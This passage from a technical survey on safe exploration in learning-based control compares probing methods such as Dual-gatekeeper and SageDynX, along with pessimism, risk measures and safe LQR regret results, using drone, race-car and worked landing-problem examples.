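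The main disadvantage of this design is that exploring takes time away from the task. Each excursion has to return to the starting region, and planning one took about 5 seconds on the real robot. Lew and colleagues accept this lost time because planning exploration and the task together is intractable, but they don't measure it. Their stopping rule is also crude, since exploration ends as soon as a safe plan to the goal exists, even if a little more learning would allow a much more efficient one.

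### A bonus for information

Other controllers probe during the task. The planner subtracts a reward for information from the mission cost:

$$\min\;\int \ell(x,u)\,dt\;-\;\gamma\log\det\big(G+\eta I\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the mission cost per unit of time, such as control effort or distance from the goal. $G$ is the information matrix of the planned trajectory, and $\eta$ is a small constant. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much extra mission cost the planner trades for information.

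The bonus does nothing to keep the agent safe, so the planner has to enforce the constraint separately, for example with a tube. If the designer instead adds the constraint to the objective as a penalty, a large enough $\gamma$ can make the bonus outweigh the penalty.

Choosing $\gamma$ is as hard as choosing the weight $\rho$ in Ritschel's version of the cautious law. If $G$ covers only the planned stretch, the bonus also keeps rewarding information at the same rate however much the controller has learned. With one unknown, doubling the information from a planned manoeuvre adds about $0.69\gamma$ at the beginning of a run and the same amount at the end, when the controller knows the unknown to three decimal places.

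### Running only the probes that pass

Naveed and colleagues use the objective above only to propose probes. Their algorithm, Dual-gatekeeper, then decides separately whether to run them. It maintains a context set by set-membership identification and repeats the following steps:

1. It plans a trajectory for the task, using the midpoint of the context set as its estimate.
2. It builds a pair of candidates for each of several durations. One is a backup policy based on the task trajectory. The other is an informative policy, which follows a proposed probe for that duration and then switches to the backup.
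3. It checks both candidates for safety and discards the pair if either one fails. Because the informative policy includes the switch to the backup, the check covers the way back as well as the probe.
4. It predicts how much more the probe would cost than the backup over the same period, counting a cheaper probe as zero. It discards the pair if this would take the total so far over a fixed exploration budget.
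5. It predicts how much each remaining probe would narrow the context set and scores it by $e^{-\lambda T}\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the predicted narrowing, $T$ is the duration and $\lambda$ sets the preference for early information.
6. It commits to the informative policy with the highest score. If no probe is left, it commits to the shortest backup that passed. If no backup passed either, it continues with the policy it committed to before.
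7. It runs the committed policy until the next planning time, updates the context set with the new data and starts again.

For example, suppose a 1-second probe would narrow the friction interval by 0.2 and a 3-second probe by 0.3. With $\lambda=0.3$ their scores are 0.148 and 0.122, so the algorithm chooses the shorter one. With $\lambda=0.1$ it would choose the longer one.

For the drone, the prediction in step 5 uses the bound on the set's width computed from the planned regressors. For the race car, the algorithm simulates each probe with many sampled friction values, applies set-membership identification to the simulated data and averages how much the set narrows. This takes more computation but allows for departures from the planned path.

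Separating the proposal from the decision makes $\gamma$ less important, because a poor value produces poor proposals but can't get an unsafe probe past the check. The proposals ignore obstacles, however, so the check may reject most of them in tight spaces. Naveed and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method by simulating a drone with two unknown drag coefficients in a narrow corridor. The corridor ruled out many probes, and the drone narrowed the interval for one coefficient by 88.8 per cent but the other by only 34.0 per cent.

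The score rewards information whether or not it is useful, so the algorithm as described will commit to any probe that is safe and within budget, even one that would teach the car almost nothing or that concerns a quantity irrelevant to the task. In Feldbaum's terms, the score measures how much an action reduces uncertainty but not how much that reduction lowers future cost. Naveed and colleagues leave the link between the two to future work. The budget limits the predicted cost of exploring, but the actual cost can exceed the budget.

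### A tube that leads back

For the drone, the backup is a tube-based plan that runs all the way to the goal, with a feedback controller that keeps the drone inside the tube. The algorithm builds a second tube around each probe. The probe passes if this tube is clear of obstacles, if the control inputs stay within their limits, and if the probe's tube $\Omega^I$ lies inside the backup's tube $\Omega^B$ at the switching time $t_s$:

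$$\Omega^I(t_s)\subseteq\Omega^B(t_s).$$

The planned probe ends on the centre line of the backup, so the last condition depends on the widths of the two tubes. If the backup's tube extends 0.5 metres to each side at that moment, a probe whose tube extends 0.4 metres passes. A probe whose tube extends 0.6 metres fails even if there is nothing nearby to hit, because the backup is guaranteed only for a drone that starts within 0.5 metres of its centre line. The most informative probes may be the hardest to verify, because fast flight reveals the most about drag, but uncertain drag also makes the drone's position less predictable at high speed.

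The proof is by induction over planning times. The drone starts inside a backup tube that leads safely to the goal. It then follows either the backup, which keeps it inside, or a probe that ends inside, so it is still in such a tube at the next planning time. The guarantee covers the whole flight and allows no probability of failure. Like set-membership identification, it depends on a correct initial set and disturbance bound, and the drone must also measure its state exactly. The theorem also assumes that the planner finds a new backup each time, although the old one stays valid if it doesn't.

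### A check by simulation

The race car has no backup that is safe by construction. Its backup candidate follows the racing line for a while and then switches to a slow policy that tracks the centre line. Naveed and colleagues assume that the slow policy is safe for every friction value in the set once the car is on the centre line. But the car could lose grip before it gets there, so the algorithm has to test the backup as well as the probe.

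The algorithm simulates each candidate 1,000 times. Each run uses one friction value, drawn at random from the current interval, and draws a new disturbance at every time step. A run fails if the car breaks a limit or has not reached the centre line by the end. The algorithm then calculates an upper bound on the failure probability from the number of failures, using the same kind of binomial formula that Hu used to certify a learned filter. The candidate passes if the bound is at most the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

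The algorithm may test up to 64 candidates at each planning time. To keep the probability that any bound is wrong below 5 per cent, it sets each test's error probability to $0.05/64$, or about 0.0008. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the upper bound on the failure probability is then 0.71 per cent. At a tolerance of 1 per cent, a candidate passes if it fails at most one of its 1,000 runs.

This guarantee covers one planning step at a time, from the car's current state and for the policies the algorithm accepts there. Each new step brings a new policy with its own allowance for failure, and nothing limits the sum of these allowances. A car that replans every 0.3 seconds commits to about 27 policies in eight seconds. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of failure, the car would get through all of them only 25 per cent of the time. That is pessimistic, because the car replaces most policies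 before it reaches their risky parts, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Lew and colleagues avoid the problem by putting all the risk into a single event, that the confidence set doesn't contain the truth.

The check also covers only the simulated time steps, so it could miss a brief violation between two of them. Because the check averages over friction, a policy that always fails on roads in the most slippery 2 per cent of the interval can still pass at a 5 per cent tolerance.

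### What the tolerance let through

In the low-friction tests, where μ was 0.45, the car had narrowed the interval for μ to 0.45–0.579 after 0.3 seconds of driving. Naveed and colleagues then tested the algorithm at three tolerances, using the same candidates and simulated runs each time.

| Tolerance | Failures of the chosen policy in 1,000 simulations | Upper bound | Result over eight seconds |
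|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.71% | No violation |
| 5% | 22 | 4.08% | Tyre-force violation |
| 10% | 66 | 9.45% | Tyre-force violation |

The 5 per cent tolerance allowed a 0.3-second probe, and the 10 per cent tolerance allowed a 1.2-second one. These results come from a single matched run at each tolerance, so they can't show how often each setting leads to a violation. Naveed and colleagues note that the runs don't establish failure rates for a whole lap either.

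A policy with a failure probability of about 2 per cent would be unlikely to fail in its only run, but averaging over friction values probably explains the violation. If all 22 failures came from the lowest friction values, they occurred at μ below about 0.453, and the test car was on such a road. A later policy could also have caused the violation, since the car replanned during the eight seconds. A designer could guard against the averaging problem by also running the simulations at the lowest friction value in the interval and requiring the probe to pass there. This is the simulated equivalent of a separate budget for each context.

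### Most of the gain came without probing

In the racing test with a 5 per cent tolerance, Naveed and colleagues also ran three cars whose planner included an information bonus. The table compares them with the three cars described earlier, which learned nothing, learned passively or probed with Dual-gatekeeper.

| Method | Lap time (s) | Cost relative to no learning | Narrowing of μ | Informative driving (s) |
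|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 244.85 | 100% | 0% | none |
| Passive learning | 77.10 | 14.9% | 99.45% | none |
| Bonus, $\gamma=0.1$ | 80.40 | 16.4% | 99.65% | 73.80 |
| Bonus, $\gamma=0.4$ | 77.90 | 15.3% | 99.97% | 71.00 |
| Bonus, $\gamma=2$ | 81.55 | 16.9% | 99.99% | 76.45 |
| Dual-gatekeeper | 76.40 | 14.5% | 99.95% | 10.50 |

Passive learning accounts for 99.6 per cent of the improvement in lap time. Probing with Dual-gatekeeper took off another 0.7 seconds. Each method has only one lap time, so that difference could be smaller than the variation between runs.

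The bonus made the car slower than passive learning at all three weights. The car drove in ways that yielded information about μ for more than 90 per cent of each lap, long after a more precise estimate could have helped it. Dual-gatekeeper probed for 10.5 seconds and learned nearly as much.

Passive learning left the friction interval about 0.003 wide. That much uncertainty changes the safe speed in a bend by about 0.2 per cent, so narrowing the interval further would gain almost no speed. Any real advantage of the probes must come from learning earlier in the lap.

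The drone tests showed the same pattern. A drone with an unknown drag coefficient had to fly past obstacles to a goal. The table gives arrival times in seconds, with mission cost relative to no learning in brackets.

| Scenario | No learning | Passive learning | Bonus | Dual-gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.68 (100%) | 10.78 (71%) | 13.98 (91%) | 9.96 (64%) |
| 2 | 16.00 (100%) | 11.76 (78%) | 11.96 (82%) | 11.64 (78%) |
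| 3 | 15.94 (100%) | 11.70 (78%) | 11.92 (81%) | 11.54 (77%) |

Passive learning achieved 81, 98 and 95 per cent of Dual-gatekeeper's cost saving in the three scenarios, so only the first shows a clear benefit from probing. The earlier tests by Naveed and colleagues can't add to this comparison because they had no passive learner. In those tests, Dual-gatekeeper's mission cost was 82.5 per cent of a conservative baseline's with one unknown drag coefficient and 81.3 per cent with two.

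The exploration budget had almost no effect. The race car used 0.66 of a budget of 8. The drone used 0.81 of about 13 in the second scenario and almost nothing in the other two. In the first scenario, the algorithm never chose a probe with a higher predicted cost than its backup. The results therefore don't show how well the budget works when exploration adds substantial cost.

Probing should matter more when the task does little to excite the system. Examples are a car that drives gently and Lew and colleagues' robot, which would learn nothing about its mass if it waited in its starting region. Naveed and colleagues didn't test a task of this kind.

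### Learning only where the task needs it

Suppose the 50-metre bend has a speed limit of 60 km/h, which requires a friction coefficient μ of at least 0.57. Once tests show that μ is at least 0.57, the car doesn't need to determine whether it is 0.6 or 1.0. A method that scores probes by how much they narrow the interval for μ would keep testing as long as it found tests that were safe and within its resource limits.

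*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for when to stop exploring. Its algorithm, SageDynX, uses a Gaussian process to maintain a set of all the dynamics consistent with the data, then solves two planning problems. The optimistic one finds the highest reward that any policy could earn under any dynamics in the set, which is an upper limit on what the agent can achieve. The pessimistic one considers only policies that are safe under all of these dynamics, and finds the highest reward it can guarantee. The agent stops exploring when the guaranteed reward is within a chosen tolerance of the optimistic one.

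On the bend with the speed limit, the optimistic speed is 60 km/h from the start, while the guaranteed speed is 53 km/h. The car keeps learning only until the guaranteed speed reaches 60 km/h or comes close enough, however wide the interval still is.

While it explores, the agent runs only policies that are safe under every remaining model and end in a known safe set. Each policy must also reach an informative state under at least one of these models. The real system may behave differently from that model, so the agent may never reach the informative state, but Prajapat and colleagues show that it still learns something. If the real path stays close to the predicted one, the agent collects the data it planned to. If the paths separate, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the agent has collected data there.

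To turn this into a guarantee, the planner has to aim for states where the uncertainty is well above the level it wants to measure. If $\epsilon_c$ is that level and $\tilde\eta$ is the largest possible noise, the planned state must have an uncertainty of at least

$$\epsilon_d=\epsilon_c+L_w\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^k\,(\epsilon_c+\tilde\eta),$$

where $H$ is the planning horizon, and $L$ and $L_w$ measure how quickly the next state and its uncertainty change with the current state. With $L=1.1$, $L_w=0.1$ and a horizon of 20 steps, $\epsilon_d$ is about 20 times $\epsilon_c$ even without noise. Noise also sets a floor on how precisely the algorithm can learn. The factor grows exponentially with the horizon whenever $L+L_w$ exceeds 1, so the formal guarantee suits short horizons best.

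With high probability, the agent never breaks a constraint, stops exploring after a finite time and ends with a policy close to the best one it could have reached through a continuous series of safe policies. It doesn't need resets and, unlike the robot of Lew and colleagues, doesn't have to return to the safe set between probes as long as it is able to. Prajapat and colleagues point out that Lew and colleagues assume the task eventually becomes feasible and don't prove that exploration reduces uncertainty.

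These results rest on strong assumptions. The agent must start in a safe set within which it can steer to any state under every model it considers possible, and it must already know the dynamics there to within $\epsilon_c$. The reward guarantee covers a finite horizon. In the worst case, finding a near-optimal policy still requires learning the dynamics everywhere the agent can safely go. For a common type of Gaussian process, Prajapat and colleagues prove that halving the acceptable reward loss at least quadruples the number of samples an algorithm may need.

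In simulation, SageDynX controlled a car that had to follow a track and a drone that had to trace a heart shape, with ten random seeds for each. Its total loss, measured against an agent that knew the true dynamics, was about a tenth of that of either an agent that didn't learn or one that explored before doing the task. The explore-first agent explored for a fixed 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car, so part of its loss comes from the exploration length its designers chose. The practical version of SageDynX uses a finite number of sampled models instead of the full set. It computed a plan for the car in about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time use.

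Neither test included an agent that learned passively while doing the task. Judging by the results of Naveed and colleagues, such an agent might have closed much of the gap, because tracking a demanding path also produces informative data.

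## When pessimism is worth its cost

In the racing and drone tests, passive learning produced most of the gain and probing added little. Those tests did not vary the factors that affect how useful probing is, such as how much the agent can learn from safe actions. A problem small enough to solve by hand shows their effects.

### A landing problem

In each round an agent chooses an input $u$ between 0 and 0.6 and lands at

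$$y=bu+w,$$

where the noise $w$ is uniform between −0.4 and 0.4. The gain $b$ is the hidden context. It is 1 or 2 with equal probability and stays fixed. The reward is the landing point $y$, and the limit is 1.

Because the noise can add 0.4, the largest safe input is 0.6 if $b$ is 1 and 0.3 if $b$ is 2. An agent that knows $b$ therefore reaches 0.6 on average in either context. An agent that doesn't know $b$ and must never cross the limit has to choose 0.3. This is the best safe input if $b$ is 2. If $b$ is 1, the agent reaches 0.3 on average and loses 0.3 per round compared with an informed agent, or 30 over 100 rounds if it doesn't learn.

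If the agent learns, its loss soon stops. At $u=0.3$ it lands between −0.1 and 0.7 if $b$ is 1, and between 0.2 and 1.0 if $b$ is 2. A landing below 0.2 means $b$ is 1, and one above 0.7 means $b$ is 2. Any landing in between is equally likely under both values, so the odds stay even. Each range is 0.8 wide and the two are offset by $u$, so a round reveals $b$ with probability $u/0.8$, which is 0.375 here. The agent needs $1/0.375\approx2.67$ rounds on average to learn $b$. If $b$ is 1, it loses an average of $0.3\times2.67\approx0.8$ in total, and if $b$ is 2 it loses nothing.

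Now suppose the designer replaces the limit with a price $C$ for each violation. If the agent knows that $b$ is 2, aiming further by a small distance $\delta$ past the safe point earns $\delta$ and raises the probability of a violation by $\delta/0.8$. This costs $C\delta/0.8$, so an informed agent never risks a violation if $C$ is above 0.8. (The cap on $u$ matters here. Without it, the agent could make up for any fixed price by landing far enough past the limit.)

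An agent that doesn't know $b$ may still want to take the risk. At $u=0.6$ it lands between 0.2 and 1.0 if $b$ is 1, which is always safe. If $b$ is 2, it lands between 0.8 and 1.6 and violates the limit with probability 0.75. It can be sure that $b$ is 2 only after landing above 1, so it violates the limit exactly once in learning this. That takes 4/3 rounds on average, and in each round it lands 0.6 further than an informed agent would. The extra distance is worth 0.8 on average, so its expected loss is $C-0.8$.

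| Input until $b$ is clear | Loss if $b=1$ | Loss if $b=2$ | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (pessimism) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 (probing) | 0 | $C-0.8$ | $(C-0.8)/2$ |

Probing has the lower average loss when $C$ is below 1.6. When $C$ is between 0.8 and 1.6, the agent therefore takes a risk that it would avoid if it knew $b$.

A designer could instead cap the probability of ever violating the limit while learning. Suppose $b$ is 2 and the agent uses the same input $u$, between 0.3 and 0.6, in every round. Each round reveals $b$ with probability $u/0.8$, and reveals it through a violation with probability $(2u-0.6)/0.8$. The agent therefore learns $b$ through a violation with probability $2-0.6/u$, the ratio of the second to the first. Averaged over both contexts this is $1-0.3/u$, and a 5 per cent cap gives $u\le0.316$. If $b$ is 1, the total loss at the largest allowed input is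 then $0.8(0.6-u)/u=0.72$, compared with 0.8 at $u=0.3$. If the cap has to hold in each context separately, the largest input is 0.308 and the loss is 0.76. Tolerating a small chance of violation gains little here because the pessimistic input already loses little.

### Time left and changing dynamics

Information is worth more when there is more time to use it. In the last round it has no later use, so the inputs can be compared on average loss alone. That loss is 0.15 for $u=0.3$ and $0.375C-0.3$ for $u=0.6$, so the larger input is better if $C$ is below 1.2.

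With more rounds to come, let $V$ be the average future loss of a pessimistic agent that still doesn't know $b$. The probability of remaining ignorant after this round is 0.625 with $u=0.3$ and 0.25 with $u=0.6$. The two inputs are equally good when

$$0.15+0.625V=0.375C-0.3+0.25V,$$

which gives $C=1.2+V$. Since $V$ is 0 in the last round and approaches 0.4 when many rounds remain, the threshold is 1.2 with one round left, 1.35 with two and almost 1.6 with ten. An agent that uses $u=0.6$ at a price between 1.2 and 1.6 accepts a higher loss now in exchange for information, which is probing in Feldbaum's sense.

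If the dynamics change, the agent has to learn again, which adds to its loss. When $b$ takes a new random value every 100 rounds and the agent knows when this happens, a pessimistic agent that learns loses 0.4 per 100 rounds on average. If the value changes every two rounds, it loses 0.12 per round, not much better than the 0.15 it would lose without learning.

Unannounced changes are worse, because an agent with a hard limit would have to stay at $u=0.3$ for ever if $b$ could jump from 1 to 2 at any moment. If violating the limit instead carries a penalty $C$, an agent that has just learned that $b$ is 1 gains 0.3 by using $u=0.6$ instead of 0.3, unless $b$ has jumped, in which case it loses $0.75C-0.6$ on average. At $C=100$, ignoring the value of information, the larger input is worthwhile only if the chance of a jump is below 0.4 per cent per round.

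### What safe actions reveal

The landing problem is easy because the safe input often reveals $b$. If the agent could see only whether it had crossed the limit, it would learn nothing from the safe input, and pessimism would lose $0.3T$ over $T$ rounds if $b$ is 1. Probing at 0.6 would still lose about $C-0.8$ if $b$ is 2, so it would beat pessimism whenever $C$ is below about $0.8+0.3T$. With 1,000 rounds, that threshold rises from 1.6 to about 301.

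*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies when safe actions reveal enough for a controller to adapt. The analysis centres on commitment, the first action after which the agent could no longer stay safe if some alternative context were the true one. The agent needs evidence against that alternative before it commits, because the result of the committing action comes too late to justify taking it.

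One of Saligrama's examples is a device with a limited thermal margin $d$. A command $u_t$ earns a reward of $u_t$, uses up $\theta u_t^2$ of the margin and produces a reading of $\theta u_t$ plus Gaussian noise. A healthy device has $\theta=0$, so it can run at full power forever, while a worn device with $\theta=1$ must stop once its margin is gone. Larger commands give more information but use up proportionally more of the margin. With an initial margin of 2 and noise of variance 1, the agent can collect at most 1 nat of evidence before it commits, however long it runs.

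To keep the probability of a violation below $1/T^2$ over $T$ rounds, the agent needs about $2\ln T$ nats of evidence before it can safely treat the device as healthy. That is 13.8 nats for 1,000 rounds, and the requirement rises with the horizon while the available evidence does not. Saligrama proves that every safe policy then has regret that grows in proportion to $T$. In this example, over a long horizon, a safe policy loses at least 18 per cent of what an informed agent gains over a cautious one. If the wear can take any value down to zero, the lower bound on the loss rises to about half of everything an informed agent could earn.

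Small changes to the device remove the obstacle. If the margin recovers by 0.1 per round, the agent can collect 13.8 nats in about 256 rounds without using more margin than it has. A sensor that measures the remaining margin directly also helps, because one safe burst of power leaves a lasting difference between a healthy and a worn device. The agent can then stop applying power and take as many readings as it needs.

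Saligrama's braking example is a favourable case for pessimism. A vehicle with unknown brakes repeatedly drives towards a wall, brakes fully and returns to its starting point. It chooses the highest speed that is safe for the weakest brakes still plausible. Each stop is safe and also measures the brakes, so regret grows only as $\sqrt{T\log T}$. A certainty-equivalent driver would hit the wall about half the time, because it would overestimate the brakes that often. More data would make the overshoot smaller but not less likely.

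### Spread, reversibility and backups

An agent that doesn't learn loses more by being pessimistic when the range of possible contexts is wide. If $b$ could be 1 or 10 in the landing problem, the safe input would be 0.06, and the agent would lose 0.54 per round if $b$ is 1. But the two contexts would also be easier to tell apart, because each round would reveal $b$ with probability 0.675. The total loss with learning is $0.54/0.675$, again 0.8. If $b$ could be 1 or 1.1, the agent would lose only about 0.05 per round but take about 15 rounds to find out, and the total would still be 0.8. For an agent that learns, the spread of contexts therefore matters mainly when time is short. This exact balance is specific to the example, and the car that had to allow for ice lost both speed and information.

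A violation causes a larger loss when its harm is irreversible. Suppose a violation ends the run, so the agent forfeits 0.6 for every remaining round. With three rounds left, it loses 1.8, which is above the highest threshold of 1.6 even before counting any damage. More time makes information more valuable, but it also increases the loss from an irreversible failure, and in the landing problem the second effect is larger.

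A backup, by contrast, can favor probing over pessimism. If it reliably catches every overshoot, the penalty for using it replaces the penalty for a violation. Suppose the backup's penalty, including any lost reward, is 1.2. Probing then has an average loss of 0.2 in the landing problem, half that of pessimism.

Data from a safe baseline policy can also help evaluate other policies before they run. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) presents a method called Dejavu that does this for a budget on expected discounted cost. New policies come from a simulator, and Dejavu estimates each one's real cost from runs of the baseline. It weights each observed cost by the probability that the new policy would have taken the same actions, divided by the probability that the baseline would. The agent switches policies only if a statistical upper bound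 on the estimate is within the budget.

The bound stays valid however often the designer checks it, so data collection can stop as soon as a policy passes. To cover an unlimited series of replacements, Dejavu divides one overall error allowance among the baselines, with half for the first, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. After a successful test, much of the allowance it used becomes available for later tests. A poor simulator leads to more rejections and more data collection, but does not weaken the guarantee.

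The weights limit how far a new policy can depart from the baseline. If the new policy chooses an action with probability 0.9 and the baseline with probability 0.5, the weight is 1.8 after one step and about 357 after ten such steps. Estimates with weights that large need a lot of data. The data also provide no evidence about actions the baseline never takes, so a baseline that always chose 0.3 in the landing problem could not be used to certify 0.6 this way. Because the method does not model the dynamics, it also cannot support the inference that one lucky landing allows.

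### Between the average and the worst case

The landing problem assumes even odds, which obscures how much the prior matters. If $b=2$ has a probability of only 10 per cent, the average loss is $0.9\times0.8=0.72$ for pessimism and $0.1(C-0.8)$ for probing, so probing is better on average when $C<8$. An agent that considers only the worse context compares 0.8 with $C-0.8$ whatever the prior, so its threshold is still 1.6.

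Conditional value at risk (CVaR) covers the range between these two positions. At level $\alpha$, it is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ approaches 0. The table applies it to the two contexts, using the average loss within each.

| Share of worst contexts | Probing beats pessimism at prices below |
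|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 |
| 50% | 4.8 |
| 25% | 2.8 |
| 10% or less | 1.6 |

At 50 per cent, for example, the worst half of outcomes for the probing agent includes all of the 10 per cent of cases where $b$ is 2, so its risk is $0.2(C-0.8)$. For the pessimistic agent, the worst half consists entirely of cases where $b$ is 1, and the risk is 0.8.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the total reward of a Bayes-adaptive agent, which depends on both the context and the noise. They prove that this is equivalent to playing against an adversary that can make any outcome up to ten times as likely when $\alpha=0.1$. For example, the adversary could make a bad context five times as likely and a run of bad luck within that context twice as likely. The resulting policy guards against uncertainty in both the context and the noise, while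 a worst-case objective over contexts usually averages over the noise. It clearly outperformed the comparison methods in experiments on two problems.

CVaR of the reward makes bad outcomes count for more, but it is not a safety constraint, because an agent can still accept a violation if the reward is large enough.

Rigter criticises worst-case planning for giving up performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely one. Minimax regret instead minimises the largest loss relative to an informed agent across all contexts. In the landing problem with $C=4$, this gives an input of 1/3 until $b$ is clear. The total loss is 0.64 in either context, compared with 0.8 for the pessimistic agent when $b$ is 1. However, if $b$ is 2, the agent has a 20 per cent chance of a violation, so minimax regret is suitable only if the designer accepts that risk.

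In *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024), Ma, Chen and Xu use one risk measure for the unknown parameters and another for the noise, and reapply both at each step as the belief about the parameters changes. As that belief narrows, pessimism about the parameters fades while caution about the noise remains. Re-evaluating the risk at every step also prevents plans that the agent would later want to abandon. In a simulated betting problem, their method gave less variable results than risk-averse and worst-case methods, particularly when there was little past data.

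### Pessimism after training in simulation

A policy that moves from a simulator to a robot without further learning stays as cautious as it was at the end of training. In the landing problem, this kind of pessimism loses 0.3 every round. Recent experiments suggest the loss can be small, at least on the tasks researchers have tried.

SPiDR (As and colleagues) simulates each step under several randomly chosen contexts and adds to the safety cost a penalty proportional to the variance of the predicted next states. The two gains in the landing problem predict average landings of $u$ and $2u$, whose variance is $u^2/4$. Doubling the input from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore quadruples this part of the penalty, even if the true gain is 1. Any noise in the simulator also adds to the variance, so the penalty increases with randomness as well as with uncertainty about the gain.

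The penalty shrinks the set of policies that meet the budget, and As and colleagues note that the agent may avoid rewarding regions that are safe in reality but uncertain in the simulator. Their theorem doesn't quantify the lost reward. In tests on two real robots, though, the pessimistic policies satisfied the constraints when first deployed and earned at least as much reward as policies from standard domain randomisation, probably because the uncertain states were also bad for the task. On a four-legged robot, the uncertainty rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over, and a robot that avoids falling is both safer and faster. On the 50-metre bend, by contrast, the driver wants the uncertain speeds, so pessimism clearly reduces the reward.

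Wendl and colleagues varied the strength of pessimism while an agent learned to swing up a pole on a simulated cart. With stronger pessimism, the agent consistently met its constraint without a significant loss of performance, although weaker settings earned more reward. This result comes from one task, and the agent's pessimism fades as it learns, whereas a SPiDR policy's does not. On their race car, about ten minutes of driving with a simulator-trained policy gave enough data to train another starting policy. The agent then improved that policy within the budget.

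### When deliberate probing adds little

The best theoretical results on the value of exploration are for the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which has dynamics $x'=Ax+Bu+w$ and a cost that is quadratic in the state and input. The matrices $A$ and $B$ are unknown, and the agent's regret is its extra cost over $T$ steps compared with the best linear controller.

Some exploration is necessary. Suppose a controller always uses $u=-0.5x$ on a system with one state variable, so the state follows $x'=(a-0.5b)x+w$. The values $a=1,b=1$ and $a=1.5,b=2$ both give $x'=0.5x+w$, so they can't be distinguished from any amount of data collected under this controller, although they need different controllers.

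Random noise can be enough for exploration. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, analyse a controller that acts on its current estimate and adds random noise to the input. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds a cost of about $T\sigma^2$ over a run of $T$ steps. The estimate's squared error shrinks to about $1/(T\sigma^2)$, and acting on the estimate adds a cost proportional to that error at each step, or about $1/\sigma^2$ over the run. The sum of the two costs is smallest when $\sigma^2=1/\sqrt T$, which makes both grow as $\sqrt T$. Simchowitz and Foster prove that no algorithm can do better than $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors. A planner that chooses its probes carefully could still reduce the cost by a constant factor, which matters in short runs.

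The first algorithms for constrained LQR had regret that grew as $T^{2/3}$. Over a million steps, that is about 10,000, compared with 1,000 for regret that grows as $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring constants. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, found that obeying the safety limits can itself supply the exploration. Their system has one state variable, and the controller must keep the expected next position within fixed bounds.

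Suppose again that $a=b=1$, with the controller $u=-0.5x$ and an upper bound of 1. At $x=1$ the expected next position is 0.5, so the controller needs no correction. At $x=4$ the expected next position would be 2, which is above the bound, so the controller has to use $u=-3$ instead of $-2$. The input is now $-0.75$ times the state, and because this ratio differs from the one at $x=1$, the two situations together determine both $a$ and $b$. Schiffer and Janson call this free exploration, because the agent has to make these corrections anyway. They prove a regret of order $\sqrt T$ if the noise is large enough to push the system towards a bound in a constant fraction of steps.

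In the second part of the same work, Schiffer and Janson (2025) removed the condition on the noise. If the noise is small, the system rarely comes near its bounds, so a controller designed without limits needs few corrections to stay within them. If the noise is large, the corrections provide information about the dynamics. Their algorithm explores with a known safe controller for about $\sqrt T$ steps (100 in a run of 10,000), then decides which case applies. The regret grows as $\sqrt T$ in both cases.

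*Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) achieves the same rate for systems with several state variables. Its algorithm finds the best policy under optimistic assumptions about the dynamics, then blends it with a known safe policy until the mixture passes a pessimistic check. The safe policy needs a margin, as in cautious adaptation. The probability of violating a constraint is limited at each step, so a 5 per cent limit allows about 500 violations of that constraint in 10,000 steps. The benchmark has the same allowance. The result therefore doesn't cover a hard limit or a cap on violations over the whole run.

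Saligrama gives an example where these results no longer apply. It is also a linear system with a quadratic cost, but one of its two inputs draws down a hidden reserve that never refills, and the agent doesn't know which one. Every safe policy then has regret proportional to $T$. In the work of Schiffer and Janson and of Hutchinson and colleagues, the limits apply separately at each step, so a safe action today doesn't reduce tomorrow's margin, and the agent can keep collecting data.

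### Can a violation have a price?

Many people would say that if a violation means a car hits a pedestrian, a designer should not weigh it against a shorter journey at all.

A limit has advantages over a penalty in the agent's objective. Without the cap on its input, the agent in the landing problem would accept a violation at $C=100$, because an input of 51 lands at 102 on average when $b$ is 2. A penalty prevents violations only if it exceeds every gain the agent can find, and a designer may overlook some of those gains. A limit also protects against errors in the reward. If the designer has overstated the value of speed, an agent with a penalty will take too many risks, while one with a limit will still respect it.

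A limit does not remove the trade-off, because someone has to choose how strict it is. With Gaussian noise, no controller can keep a system inside a bounded region with certainty, so designers have to accept some probability of failure. The level they accept implies how much reward they would give up to avoid a violation. In the landing problem with even odds, each extra percentage point of violation probability raises the average total reward by 0.016. A cap of 5 per cent therefore makes sense on average only if a violation is as bad as losing exactly 1.6 units of reward. If it is less bad, the designer should let the agent probe freely, and if it is worse, the cap should be zero. A designer may still choose 5 per cent for other reasons, such as a legal standard, but should know what the choice implies.

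The form of the limit also matters. Saligrama's bounds assume a cap on the probability of any violation in every plausible context. They do not cover a budget for the total number of violations. In related problems, such a budget permits the exploration that the cap forbids and allows near-optimal learning. A budget may be reasonable when a violation overheats a part, but not when it injures someone.

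How much performance an agent loses when violations are forbidden outright depends on what it can learn safely. If the agent can see where it lands, it loses at most 0.8 in total on average by never crossing the limit, however many rounds follow, and few designers would risk an injury to avoid that loss. If it can see only whether it crossed the limit, the same rule makes it lose 0.3 per round for as long as it runs, when $b$ is 1. The designer can still refuse to let it probe, or can look for a better sensor, a safe test site or a backup that makes the probe harmless.
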